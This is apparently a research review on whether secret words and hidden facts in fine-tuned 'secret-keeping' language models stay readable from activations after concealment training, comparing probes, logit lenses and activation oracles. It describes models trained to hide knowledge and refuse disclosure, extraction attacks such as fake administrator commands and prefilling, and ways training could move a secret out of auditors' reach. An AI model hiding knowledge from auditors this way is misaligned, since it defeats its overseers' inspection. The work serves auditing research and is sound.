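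Work on other kinds of probe suggests that holding out entire models could make a large difference. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared two ways of testing probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy varied across random splits with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Holding out one entire dataset at a time raised the standard deviation to 0.25 to 0.30, so a probe's accuracy depended mainly on which dataset was held out.

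Bersia and Gaintseva ran one test that partly does this. They fitted probes on models with one type of training, tested them on models with another, and report that the probes transferred well. Simple memorisation is a less likely explanation here because the probes had not seen the test models. But models with the same secret word shared much of their training data, so they may have shared quirks too. The test also left out the arithmetic and other unrelated prompts, where memorisation is the most plausible explanation for the high accuracy.

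Another option is to fit the probe on the original model only. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe for true and false statements on the unmodified model, confirms that it works on kinds of statements it was not fitted on, and then applies it unchanged to fine-tuned versions. Such a probe can't have learned to recognise a fine-tuned model, because it was fitted without data from one. For a secret word, one could fit the probe on activations from the original model as it writes about moons, leaves and so on. A success would be fairly convincing evidence that the secret is readable, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because the probe would miss a secret that the fine-tuned model represents in a new way.

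Very high accuracy also can't show which of two models represents something more strongly. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applied probes for 164 conceptual distinctions to a model at different points in its training. Median accuracy was 65% before training, 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint and 99.9% at the end. Accuracy hardly changed after that first checkpoint, but the probe's margin, roughly how far activations lie from the boundary between the two classes, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. If weak and strong secret-keeping models both score 99%, a researcher should compare margins or use a harder test.

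### Traces of narrow training

A secret can also be easy to read because the training data were too uniform, as with the early Taboo models that Cywiński and colleagues trained without unrelated chat data. The activations do contain information about the secret in such cases, but this results from a flaw in the training and is weak evidence about secrets that a model acquires in other ways.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran 33 fine-tuned models, including six Taboo models, on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They averaged the difference in activations from the original model over the first five tokens of each text and converted it into words. They also added the difference back into the activations to see what the model would write. An auditor with these results and five questions to the models identified the general subject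 of the fine-tuning 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an auditor that could only chat with the models, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think that this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the trace's direction with the original model's values. The models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, as expected, but two of the three did better on ordinary text, so the trace had been hurting their performance on it.

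Adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the trace. The trace was much weaker with one unrelated document for every ten about the topic, and with equal amounts of each, the auditor could no longer reliably identify the topic. But some models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, then learned the intended facts less well.

Bersia and Gaintseva's results show a similar pattern, although they didn't set out to test this. Half of their models trained only on secret-word data, and the other half on an equal mix of that and ordinary chat. On unrelated prompts, the difference lens ranked "moon", "wave", "leaf" and "flag" between 352 and 3,770 in the cooperative models without ordinary chat. In those with it, the same words ranked between about 21,000 and 39,000. ("Book" ranked poorly in both.)

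This dilution could easily distort a comparison of weak and strong concealment. Concealment training adds examples that don't convey the secret, such as refusals, and these may dilute the trace just as ordinary chat does. The secret would then become harder to read for a reason unrelated to concealment.

### Guessing from the text or from background knowledge

A decoder that names the secret may have worked it out from reconstructed text (text inversion) or from what it knew already.

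*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the first possibility with logic and maths problems. Some versions of a problem lacked a fact needed to solve it, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers gave an oracle activations from the same neutral words (for example, "That means we only need to") in a complete and an incomplete version, and asked it whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, so it seems to have responded to the words themselves and hardly at all to the model's different states.

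They encountered the second possibility with Chinese models that lie about politically censored topics. An oracle given no activations answered at least as well as one given them. The oracle was a version of the same Chinese model, so it had already learned the censored facts. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks whose answers can't be inferred from the nearby text.

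Li and colleagues had found much the same with two earlier kinds of decoder. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time on average when it saw only the text. The better of the two decoders, which received activations, also scored 64%. The researchers then asked about fictional people. When only the model under study had been trained on facts about these people, both decoders scored zero. When only the decoders had been trained on them, they gave the right answer 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the activations can't have supplied the facts.

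Some criticism of oracles may be too harsh. Jakkli and colleagues also found that an oracle could barely detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. Bauer and colleagues attribute this largely to oracles' tendency to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a flattering reply than for an ordinary one in 83% of pairs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same kind of pairwise measure and got at most 60%.

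Secret words are a better test than most, provided the text doesn't give them away. Torrielli and colleagues took activations from prompts like "Hint me", before the model had replied. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time on average. All four oracles did much better, so they must have read something about the word from the activations. This argument doesn't work for activations from a finished hint, because an oracle could reconstruct a sentence about tides from them and guess "moon", as a human player would.

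### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To learn how concealment training affects readability, researchers need pairs of models that differ only in that training. The amount of secret-bearing data is probably the hardest thing to match. Bersia and Gaintseva's cooperative and strict models were both trained on hints, but the strict ones were also trained on refusals and control examples. Such additions either replace some of the hints, which leaves less data about the secret, or make the hints a smaller share of a larger dataset. One solution is to give the cooperative model an ordinary conversation for every refusal the strict model gets. Researchers should also check that both models are equally good at using the secret, for instance by comparing the quality of their hints.

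The models should be given the same prompts and, in at least one condition, the same replies. Otherwise, the secret will look more readable in a model that gives hints than in one that refuses, because the hints are about the secret. Reply length can also affect the result, because Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle receives one activation for each token of the reply, and Bauer and colleagues found that oracles invent less when they receive more activations. But a model may not need its secret to process a neutral reply supplied to both models, such as "I understand". If neither model's secret is readable there, the models may not have recalled it. Adding a task that neither model can do without the secret would help rule this out.

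Both models should also start from the same base model. Torrielli and colleagues could read secret words best a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B, but three quarters of the way through Qwen3.6-27B. In Qwen, an oracle was right 41% of the time at that depth but only 6% halfway through. Comparing a weak Gemma model with a strong Qwen model would mostly reflect such differences.

Random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, need to vary within each group and match between groups. Bersia and Gaintseva trained all their models with a single seed. Their five words provide some replication, but Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's accuracy can differ tenfold from one secret word to another. The best comparison is therefore between weak and strong models trained on the same word, with several of each. Three hundred replies from one model give a precise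 estimate for that model, but don't measure how much another training run would differ.

Finally, the same decoder should read both models, with the same question and answer format, and it should not have been trained on activations from either one. The "leaf" oracle was trained on a model whose secret word was "leaf" and rarely named the word, so a decoder trained on only one of the two models could make that model's secret look harder to read.

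## What concealment training could do to the secret inside a model

A Taboo model, which gives hints about a secret word, needs the word even if it never discloses it. Cywiński and colleagues reason that a model must represent its secret internally in order to use it, and that methods which read its activations should therefore be able to find the secret. If so, stronger concealment training shouldn't make the secret unreadable. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

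1. The model still uses its secret after concealment training.
2. When a model uses its secret on a prompt, it represents the secret in its activations on that prompt.
3. Researchers read the activations on prompts where the model uses the secret.
4. If the secret is in those activations, an available method can recover it.

### From using a secret to representing it

Training against disclosure could damage the knowledge itself, so researchers need to check that a model still has its secret afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) requires this check. The researchers trained models to find security flaws in code but not report those a weaker overseer would miss. If such a model had lost the ability to find these flaws, researchers could not judge an extraction method by its failure to reveal them. They therefore measure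 "retention", the share of hard cases in which the model names the right flaw in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

Their concealment training also protects this knowledge. Like AuditBench, it uses KTO, which trains on replies labeled good or bad. On the hard cases, a silent reply counts as good only if the model's chain of thought correctly identifies the flaw. Most secret-keeping models don't write out their reasoning, so the nearest equivalent for a Taboo model is to test whether its hints are still good.

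An example from Cywiński and colleagues suggests that a model uses a representation of the secret to give good hints, although it could have learned by rote to mention alchemists and wedding rings without linking them to "gold". They asked a "gold" model for a clue and applied the logit lens to the markers that open the assistant's turn. "Gold" came first, and the top 100 tokens included the word in Turkish, Hungarian, Russian and Chinese. The training data never contained "gold", and the activations couldn't reflect the hint because the model hadn't started writing it. The model had apparently inferred the concept in training and recalled it before writing.

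### How much the activations must contain

A result from information theory supports the step from use to representation without relying on any particular reading method. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, apply it to the layers of neural networks. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, written X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

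I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits one variable reveals about another. X is the secret, Y is the activations at some layer, and Z is the text the model writes. If the text reveals something about the secret, the activations must reveal at least as much.

This holds only if the text depends on the secret through those activations alone. One requirement is that the activations cover every token position, because later layers can use attention to retrieve information from any earlier position. In the Secret Side Constraint model, which follows instructions encoded in the prompt, Cywiński and colleagues found the word "demonstrate" in the activations at the token that completed its encoding. A method applied only to the reply's activations might have missed it.

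The inequality also requires that no later layer add the secret from its own weights. This is a problem for Taboo models because fine-tuning can change weights in many layers. If only layers 25 and above add "moon", the activations at layer 18 may reveal nothing about the word even though the hints do. The condition holds at the last layer if fine-tuning leaves the final normalisation and output matrix unchanged, but activations there may reflect little more than the next word of the hint.

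Putting the secret in the prompt avoids this problem, since the model's weights are the same whatever the secret is. Two studies from 2026 found that such secrets affect ordinary writing even when models refuse to disclose them. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser (the same model by default) then saw two stories written with different secrets and picked the one written with a given secret word. The secret word never appeared in the stories, but for five of the seven models the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. One story written with the secret "violin" describes a slender stringed instrument of glowing amber wood.

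These accuracies imply a minimum amount of information. By Fano's inequality, a guesser that is right 79% of the time in a balanced two-way test must have received at least 0.26 bits out of a possible 1. The activations that produced the stories, taken over all positions, must therefore contain at least that much.

Holtzman and West also told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret. One model whose word was "patience" then wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at speed. Most guessers scored below chance because the stories suggested something other than the secret. GPT-5.4 was right only 8.8% of the time, and since anyone could reverse its answers, its stories must contain at least 0.57 bits of information about the secret. Under the milder instruction, it scored 42%, which implies a minimum of only 0.02 bits. But with DeepSeek V3.2, the stronger instruction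 lowered accuracy from 78% only to 47.5%, about the level of chance.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight commercial models to keep a number secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. But the researchers used answers to harmless requests to recover every two-digit number in their test for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers for Opus. They link the leak to the models systematically avoiding the secret value. With Opus, accuracy per digit was 5% under a terse confidentiality instruction and 64% under a detailed policy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed no detectable leak for numbers of four or more digits.

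The inequality adds little in these two studies, because "every position" includes where the prompt states the secret. The studies are more useful as evidence that a model can refuse every request for a secret while the secret still affects its other writing. However, both use instructions rather than training, and training against disclosure might work differently.

The inequality also sets no minimum on what the activations contain about a secret when the text reveals nothing about it. When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes, for example, guessers did no better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.

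### From containing a secret to being readable

A probe or an oracle may be unable to read a secret even when the activations must contain information about it. Alain and Bengio fitted probes after each block of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name what the image showed. Each layer can only lose information about the image, yet the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The network discards information while putting what remains into a form that a simple classifier can use.

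*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. They contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans in the standard sense, but a reader who can't break the code gets nothing from them. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for information as a Bayesian agent would measure it.

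The inequality therefore doesn't show that an available method will recover the secret. Training could in principle change the secret's form in the middle layers so that existing tools miss it, while leaving its effect on the text intact. Ordinary concealment training probably doesn't optimize for this, since its loss depends only on the text, but it could still happen as a side effect.

### Refusing without recalling the secret

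The most serious objection is to prompts that demand the secret word, because a model can refuse them based on the request alone, without retrieving the word. Cywiński and colleagues make this point about their own models, especially Taboo.

They tested the same reading methods on two kinds of prompt. Standard prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking the Taboo model for a hint or the User Gender model how to improve one's posture. Direct prompts demand the secret. As in the tests of attacks, an auditor read the exchange and guessed the secret, but it now usually had the output of one reading method too. The results, again as percentages or scores out of 100, were:

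| Auditor also sees | Taboo, standard | Taboo, direct | Side Constraint, standard | Side Constraint, direct | User Gender, standard | User Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder features, as descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
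| Autoencoder features, as tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

For Taboo, the success rate with the logit lens drops from 84% to 4%. This somewhat exaggerates the change in the activations, because on standard prompts the auditor also reads a hint, and it succeeds 42% of the time with the hint alone. The lens still adds a lot on those prompts. When the auditor received lens output from the original model instead, its success rate fell to 19%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuned model.

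The other two models show no such drop, and the best method for each does slightly better on direct prompts. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the better results to less interference from unrelated words in the prompt and reply. These models probably differ from the Taboo model because of when each needs its secret. The researchers read the Secret Side Constraint model at the encoded string, which it seems to decode as it reads the prompt, regardless of its answer. They read the User Gender model at words such as "my" in the question, where it may routinely represent the user's gender. The Taboo word isn't tied to the text of a direct prompt in this way, and the model needs it only to give a hint.

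A better reading method recovers the secret more often from the same kind of prompt. Karvonen and colleagues gave their activation oracle the activations from direct prompts, such as a demand for the secret word, and asked it for the secret. It was right 21% of the time on Taboo, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On Secret Side Constraint, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The Taboo comparison is approximate because they used models with 20 different secret words, while the earlier figure comes from models with three.

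The limitations of earlier methods therefore caused at least part of the apparent missing recall. Accuracy also depends on which tokens' activations the oracle receives. It did noticeably better on Taboo when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For an oracle with narrower training, this change alone raised accuracy from 4% to 22%.

The gap between hints and refusals may also be smaller for oracles than for the logit lens. Torrielli and colleagues' four oracles named 22% to 43% of secret words from requests for a hint, which isn't far above the 21% from refusals. The comparison is rough because the oracles were different and so were some of the models, but it suggests that a Taboo model's activations often carry some information about its word even when it refuses.

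There is also evidence that fine-tuning can add a concept to the activations on every prompt. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where, as in Taboo, the model has to infer something never stated in the data. In one task, it learned a consistent preference for risky or safe options. The vectors that the LoRA matrices added in a single layer lay almost exactly along one line across both a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

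If a Taboo model stored its word this way, the word would be in its activations during refusals too. The results on direct prompts suggest that Cywiński and colleagues' Taboo models don't store it this way, or that the constant part is weak. Their training data includes ordinary chat, which could teach a model to leave the word out when it is irrelevant.

Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows that recall can depend on how a question is asked. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. The models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50%. Oracles that saw activations from little more than a person's name did better on the yes-or-no questions than the Llama and Qwen models themselves, which suggests that a model can also represent a fact but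 fail to use it.

If a model can refuse a question without recalling its secret, one remedy is to ask questions it can't answer without the secret. A reader of Cywiński and colleagues' study suggested asking a Taboo model for a word unrelated to its secret word, or asking a User Gender model what to wear to a wedding. The researchers agreed that such questions would probably make a model recall its secret, but pointed out that they resemble the standard prompts. The direct prompts were meant to extract the secret. In the researchers' view, asking for an unrelated word first and then for the secret would unfairly favour the methods that read activations.

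That concern makes sense when comparing reading methods with attacks, but not when comparing weak and strong concealment, where both models get the same question. A question that forces recall is useful in the second case because it distinguishes a model that has stopped recalling its secret during refusals from one whose secret has become harder to read in general.

### Three models that disclose equally rarely

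Stronger concealment training could leave the secret's representation unchanged but block the secret from reaching the output. It could also make the model recall the secret less, or move the secret to a different part of the network. A simplified example shows that a tester who sees only the replies can't tell these outcomes apart.

Suppose two Taboo models have the secret words "moon" and "leaf", and one direction in their activations distinguishes them. Along this direction, both models' activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of +a for the "moon" model and −a for the "leaf" model. A probe that labels positive values "moon" and negative values "leaf" is right with probability Φ(a), the share of a standard normal distribution below a.

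Let p be the probability that a model discloses its word when asked. It rises with the strength of the signal, a, and falls with r, the strength of suppression in later layers:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − r

Only signal along the original direction counts here, because the later layers look for the word there. With weak concealment, let a and r both be 2, so that the model discloses its word half the time. Stronger training then brings a − r down to −4 in one of three ways:

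| Outcome | a | r | Disclosure | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak concealment, for comparison | 2 | 2 | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Blocked output | 2 | 6 | 1.8% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Reduced recall | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.8% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Moved secret | 0, with a signal of 2 along a new direction | 4 | 1.8% | 50% | 97.7% |

All three strongly concealing models disclose the word 1.8% of the time. A probe fitted on the weakly concealing models works as well as before if training has only blocked the output, does slightly better than chance if recall has dropped, and is useless if the secret has moved. Fitting a new probe on the strongly concealing models restores the original accuracy only if the secret has moved. If recall has dropped, no probe can exceed 57.9% accuracy, because the signal is small compared with the noise.

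A change in the representation can also make a model more resistant without any increase in suppression. If suppression stayed at 2, reduced recall would lower disclosure to 14%, and moving the secret would lower it to 12%.

Averaging can hide a large drop in recall. If a probe uses the mean of 25 activations with independent noise, the noise shrinks fivefold. A signal of 0.2 then becomes as easy to detect as a signal of 1 in a single activation, and accuracy rises from 57.9% to 84%. With 100 activations, accuracy returns to 97.7%, although the signal is a tenth of its original strength. Noise at neighbouring tokens isn't independent, so the effect is smaller in practice. But probes that average over an entire reply, like Bersia and Gaintseva's, could still miss a substantial change.

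Reduced recall can also mean that the model recalls its word fully in a few replies and not at all in the others, which is how Cywiński and colleagues describe their Taboo models. If the signal is 2 in one reply out of ten and zero in the rest, the average is again 0.2, and the original probe is right 54.8% of the time. Some of its correct answers would be very confident, whereas a weak signal in every reply would shift all the scores slightly toward the right answer. Looking at individual scores as well as overall accuracy would help distinguish the two patterns.

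### What each outcome predicts

If training only blocks the output, methods that worked on the weak model should work equally well on the strong one, for refusals as well as hints. The secret should be visible in the middle layers and fade only near the end of the network. There is some evidence that Taboo models block their word this way. When Cywiński and colleagues prefilled a reply with a lead-in to the secret word, the "gold" model rarely refused and often continued with a wrong word such as "secret", as if only the correct English word were unavailable. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the output scores of fine-tuned and original models, reports that Taboo training suppresses the secret word but leaves related words exposed. For a model whose secret word was "smile", the comparison brought up "selfies" and "photographers".

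If concealment training reduces recall, all methods, including newly fitted probes, should do worse on prompts that the model can refuse. They should do as well as before when the model gives hints or answers other questions that require the secret. This is plausible if the training consists of refusals, because refusals look much the same for every secret word. If the secret also becomes harder to read in hints, and the hints get worse, the training has probably damaged the model's knowledge of the secret.

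If concealment training moves the secret, probes trained beforehand should fail and probes trained afterward should succeed, perhaps at a different layer or token position. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that such a move is possible. In one task, they trained a single added vector to give the model knowledge of a mathematical function. Five training runs on the same function, with different random seeds, produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. Since many directions can apparently give a model the same knowledge, it could switch to another one without losing the ability to use its secret.

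The same results mean that a failed probe isn't enough to show that concealment training moved the secret. Two weak models with the same word may already represent it along different directions because of their random seeds. Researchers would first have to show that a probe fitted on some weak models works on others with the same word. They would also have to test the new probe on strong models left out of the fitting.

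When the logit lens fails to find the secret, the result is harder to interpret. Researchers can't refit the lens, so it could miss a secret that has moved, just as it would miss one the model no longer recalls. An oracle trained on the original model has a similar weakness. Of the methods above, a refitted probe is therefore the most direct way to tell whether the secret has moved or the model recalls it less.

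The outcomes can occur together. A model might block the English word, recall it less often during refusals and represent it along a slightly different direction. In the example above, if the secret moved to a new direction and fell to half its strength, the original probe would score 50% and a new one only 84%.

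## Weak and strong concealment compared on a secret word

The cooperative and strict models of Bersia and Gaintseva offer the most direct test of these predictions for a secret word. Both learned to hint at the word, but only the strict models learned to refuse requests for it. An activation oracle found the word far less often in the strict models, even when both processed identical text. However, the strict models were only slightly more resistant to extraction, because the cooperative models hardly ever disclosed the word either.

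### Twenty models and five conditions

All 20 models are fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the five secret words. In the training conversations, the assistant describes the word, its uses or things people associate with it. The researchers filtered out conversations that contained the word or a close variant, such as a plural or compound. For the strict models, they added examples of refusing direct requests for the word, and control examples meant to stop the models from refusing unrelated questions.

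For each word, they trained one cooperative and one strict model on this material alone (the "pure" models), and another pair on an equal mix of this material and ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset (the "mixed" models).

They then collected activations under five conditions, each with 100 prompts:

- **Hint requests** ask for a clue to the word.
- **Direct demands** try to make the model state the word, for example by imitating an administrator's command or claiming that the game is over.
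- **Silent thinking** prompts ask the model to picture the word without revealing it.
- **Fixed replies** follow a request for a hint, but the researchers supply the reply, a neutral phrase such as "Okay, got it", and record the activations as the model processes it.
- **Unrelated questions** cover things like arithmetic, where the word is of no use.

Except in the fixed-reply condition, each model wrote three replies to every prompt, or about 300 replies per condition. The reading methods used activations only from the replies, not from the prompts.

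### How often the models disclosed the word or refused

The researchers counted a reply as a disclosure if it contained the secret word. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of replies that disclosed the word, followed by the percentage that were refusals, both averaged over the five words.

| Condition | Cooperative, pure | Cooperative, mixed | Strict, pure | Strict, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
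| Hint request | 0.9 / 0 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 0.3 / 22.8 | 0.4 / 36.4 |
| Direct demand | 0.9 / 1.3 | 1.6 / 8.7 | 0 / 92.4 | 0 / 93.8 |
| Silent thinking | 1.0 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 10.7 | 0.1 / 53.6 | 0.2 / 62.5 |
| Unrelated question | 0.2 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |

Strict training greatly increased refusals but could reduce disclosure only slightly, because the cooperative models already rarely disclosed the word. When users directly demanded the word, the cooperative models disclosed it in about 1.2% of their replies, while the strict models never disclosed it in about 3,000 replies. The cooperative models usually responded to these demands by continuing the game, often with another hint.

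The pure cooperative models for "flag" and "wave" never disclosed their words on direct demands, so their strict versions could not show a measurable gain in resistance. If the word is harder to read in those strict versions, a drop in disclosure can't explain it. The main difference between the two kinds of model is that the cooperative ones give hints instead of the word, while the strict ones refuse.

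The study also didn't test prefilling, user persona sampling, many-shot jailbreaking or raw text completion. The fixed replies resemble prefilling, but they are complete and harmless, and the model doesn't continue them. The only attacks in the test are direct requests, which strict training covers. Prefilling might not have revealed much difference between the two kinds of model, since Cywiński and colleagues rarely extracted the word from their Taboo models with it. Still, nobody has shown that the strict models withstand any kind of attack that the cooperative ones don't.

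### How often an oracle recovered the word

The oracle, trained only on the original Qwen3-8B, was given the activations from each reply and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" Claude Sonnet judged 25 of the oracle's answers per model and condition. The oracle named the exact word for 93% of the cooperative models' replies to hint requests, but only 36% of the strict models'. Counting near misses, such as "tree" for "leaf", raises these figures only to 95% and 41%.

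A simpler check covers all of the roughly 300 answers: whether the oracle's answer contains the word. The percentages, averaged over the five words, were:

| Condition | Cooperative, pure | Cooperative, mixed | Strict, pure | Strict, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint request | 94 | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| Direct demand | 74 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent thinking | 82 | 48 | 20 | 18 |
| Fixed reply | 68 | 84 | 2 | 3 |
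| Unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(For unrelated questions, the figures for the mixed models come from Claude Sonnet's judgments.)

The gap on hint requests is partly due to the strict models sometimes refusing to give a hint. Suppose the oracle never finds the word in a refusal, which is close to what happened with the strict models on direct demands. Then the 44% for the pure strict models comes entirely from the 77% of hint requests they didn't refuse, so the oracle succeeded on 57% of those. The same calculation gives 66% for the mixed strict models. The corresponding figures for the cooperative models are 94% and 81%, so a substantial gap remains.

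The calculation matters more for silent thinking. Among replies that weren't refusals, the oracle would have found the word 54% of the time in the mixed cooperative models and 49% in the mixed strict ones, so refusals could explain almost all of the difference between the mixed models. They explain less of the difference between the pure models, where the figures are 82% for the cooperative models and 42% for the strict ones.

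When the models were directly told to reveal the word, the oracle mostly read hints from the cooperative models and refusals from the strict ones. A hint can reveal the word to anyone who reads it, so the drop from 74% to zero may reflect the difference in replies as much as any difference in the models' hidden states.

### The word's rank inside the oracle

An oracle can come close to the right answer without giving it. To measure how close, Bersia and Gaintseva recorded the oracle's own activations at layer 33 of 36 as it wrote its answers, and averaged them over the tokens of each answer. They then applied the logit lens, using the oracle's output layer, and noted the secret word's rank. The table gives the median rank over 30 prompts for each pure model, where 1 is the best rank.

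| Condition | Model | book | flag | leaf | moon | wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint request | Cooperative | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | Strict | 1 | 23 | 235 | 10 | 62 |
| Direct demand | Cooperative | 1 | 18 | 93 | 10 | 24 |
| | Strict | 4,429 | 7,382 | 76,800 | 9,992 | 25,700 |
| Silent thinking | Cooperative | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| | Strict | 23 | 7,555 | 7,026 | 132 | 962 |
| Fixed reply | Cooperative | 7 | 245 | 5,842 | 193 | 237 |
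| | Strict | 663 | 26,600 | 58,000 | 14,600 | 24,300 |
| Unrelated question | Cooperative | 1,411 | 12,400 | 61,700 | 4,015 | 18,900 |
| | Strict | 451 | 4,558 | 42,900 | 1,095 | 14,400 |

By chance, a word would rank about 76,000th. On direct demands, "moon" ranks in the top 0.01% of tokens for the cooperative model and the top 7% for the strict one. On hint requests, the difference is much smaller, with "moon" ranking 1st for the cooperative model and 10th for the strict one.

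The rank of 9,992 for "moon" doesn't show that the oracle read anything about the word in the strict model, even though it is far above the middle of the vocabulary. Asking for a secret word probably favours common nouns over punctuation and word fragments, whatever the activations contain. On unrelated questions, where the oracle never named the word, "moon" ranks even higher in the strict model, at 1,095.

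The averaging also makes the ranks look worse than the oracle's actual guesses. Most tokens of an answer such as "The secret word in the text is 'moon'" have nothing to do with moons, and averaging over them pushes the word down the ranking. The researchers also report ranks at the single token where the oracle's guess appears. On fixed replies, the words' median ranks at that token are between 1 and 3 for the pure cooperative models. For the strict models, they range from 11 for "book" to 690 for "flag", with "moon" at 89. The gap is smaller than in the table but appears for every word.

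### Identical text, different readability

The fixed replies are the most informative condition because they rule out differences in wording. Both kinds of model process the same hint request and the same reply, so their activations can differ only because their weights differ. The same oracle also answers the same question about both sets of activations. The secret word ranks 10 to 110 times lower in the strict models, and the oracle names it 2% or 3% of the time, compared with 68% or 84% for the other models.

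Some decoders favour one guess, which can be right for some models by chance. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested Taboo models with 20 secret words and found that their decoder often mentioned "book" whatever the secret was. In Bersia and Gaintseva's study, however, the oracle answered "book" for 98% of fixed replies from the pure cooperative "book" model and for only 9% of those from the strict one. A tendency to guess "book" from the text alone would have produced similar figures for both.

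A more complete check would count how often a decoder names the wrong secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 Taboo models whose words were "moon", "ship" or "snow". Each model received the same prompts asking for its secret, and a natural language autoencoder described the activations at each prompt token. The descriptions mentioned the model's own word at 12% to 25% of these tokens, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Activations on identical text can therefore reveal different secrets in different models, although this study didn't compare weak and strong concealment.

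Reduced recall is a plausible explanation for the gap on fixed replies. A cooperative model learned to give hints whenever the user talks about the game, so it may prepare one even while it processes "Okay, got it". A strict model also learned from replies that don't use the word, so it may be less likely to recall the word while it processes a noncommittal reply, even though the user asked for a hint.

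Some information about the word probably does reach the oracle from the strict models. At the token where the oracle names its guess, all five words rank higher on fixed replies than on unrelated questions. For example, "moon" rises from 238th to 89th and "leaf" from 2,514th to 231st. But a neutral reply might shift the oracle's guesses toward words like these for other reasons, and a check with wrong words would help test that.

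### The difference lens disagrees about fixed replies

The difference logit lens, which compares a fine-tuned model's average activations with the original's, doesn't involve an oracle. These are the median ranks over the five secret words, using the version of each token with a leading space:

| Condition | Cooperative, pure | Strict, pure | Cooperative, mixed | Strict, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
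| Hint request | 6 | 20 | 8 | 39 |
| Direct demand | 22 | 76,200 | 266 | 73,200 |
| Silent thinking | 10 | 2,401 | 42 | 4,274 |
| Fixed reply | 2,486 | 5,483 | 16,000 | 5,341 |
| Unrelated question | 734 | 50,700 | 37,600 | 41,400 |

On hint requests, the two kinds of model look fairly similar. Among the pure models, "book", "flag" and "wave" rank higher in the strict version than in the cooperative one, and "moon" falls only from 6th to 18th, but "leaf" falls from 6th to 514th. On direct demands, the strict models' median rank is about what chance would give. Reduced recall would produce this pattern, with the secret readable in hints but not in refusals, although here too the replies themselves differ.

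On fixed replies, the lens shows no consistent difference. The secret word ranks higher in the strict model in six of the ten pairs. The lens and oracle results differ most strikingly for the mixed "flag" models. The lens ranks "flag" about 41,500th in the cooperative model and 949th in the strict model, but the oracle names it 89% of the time in the cooperative model and never in the strict model.

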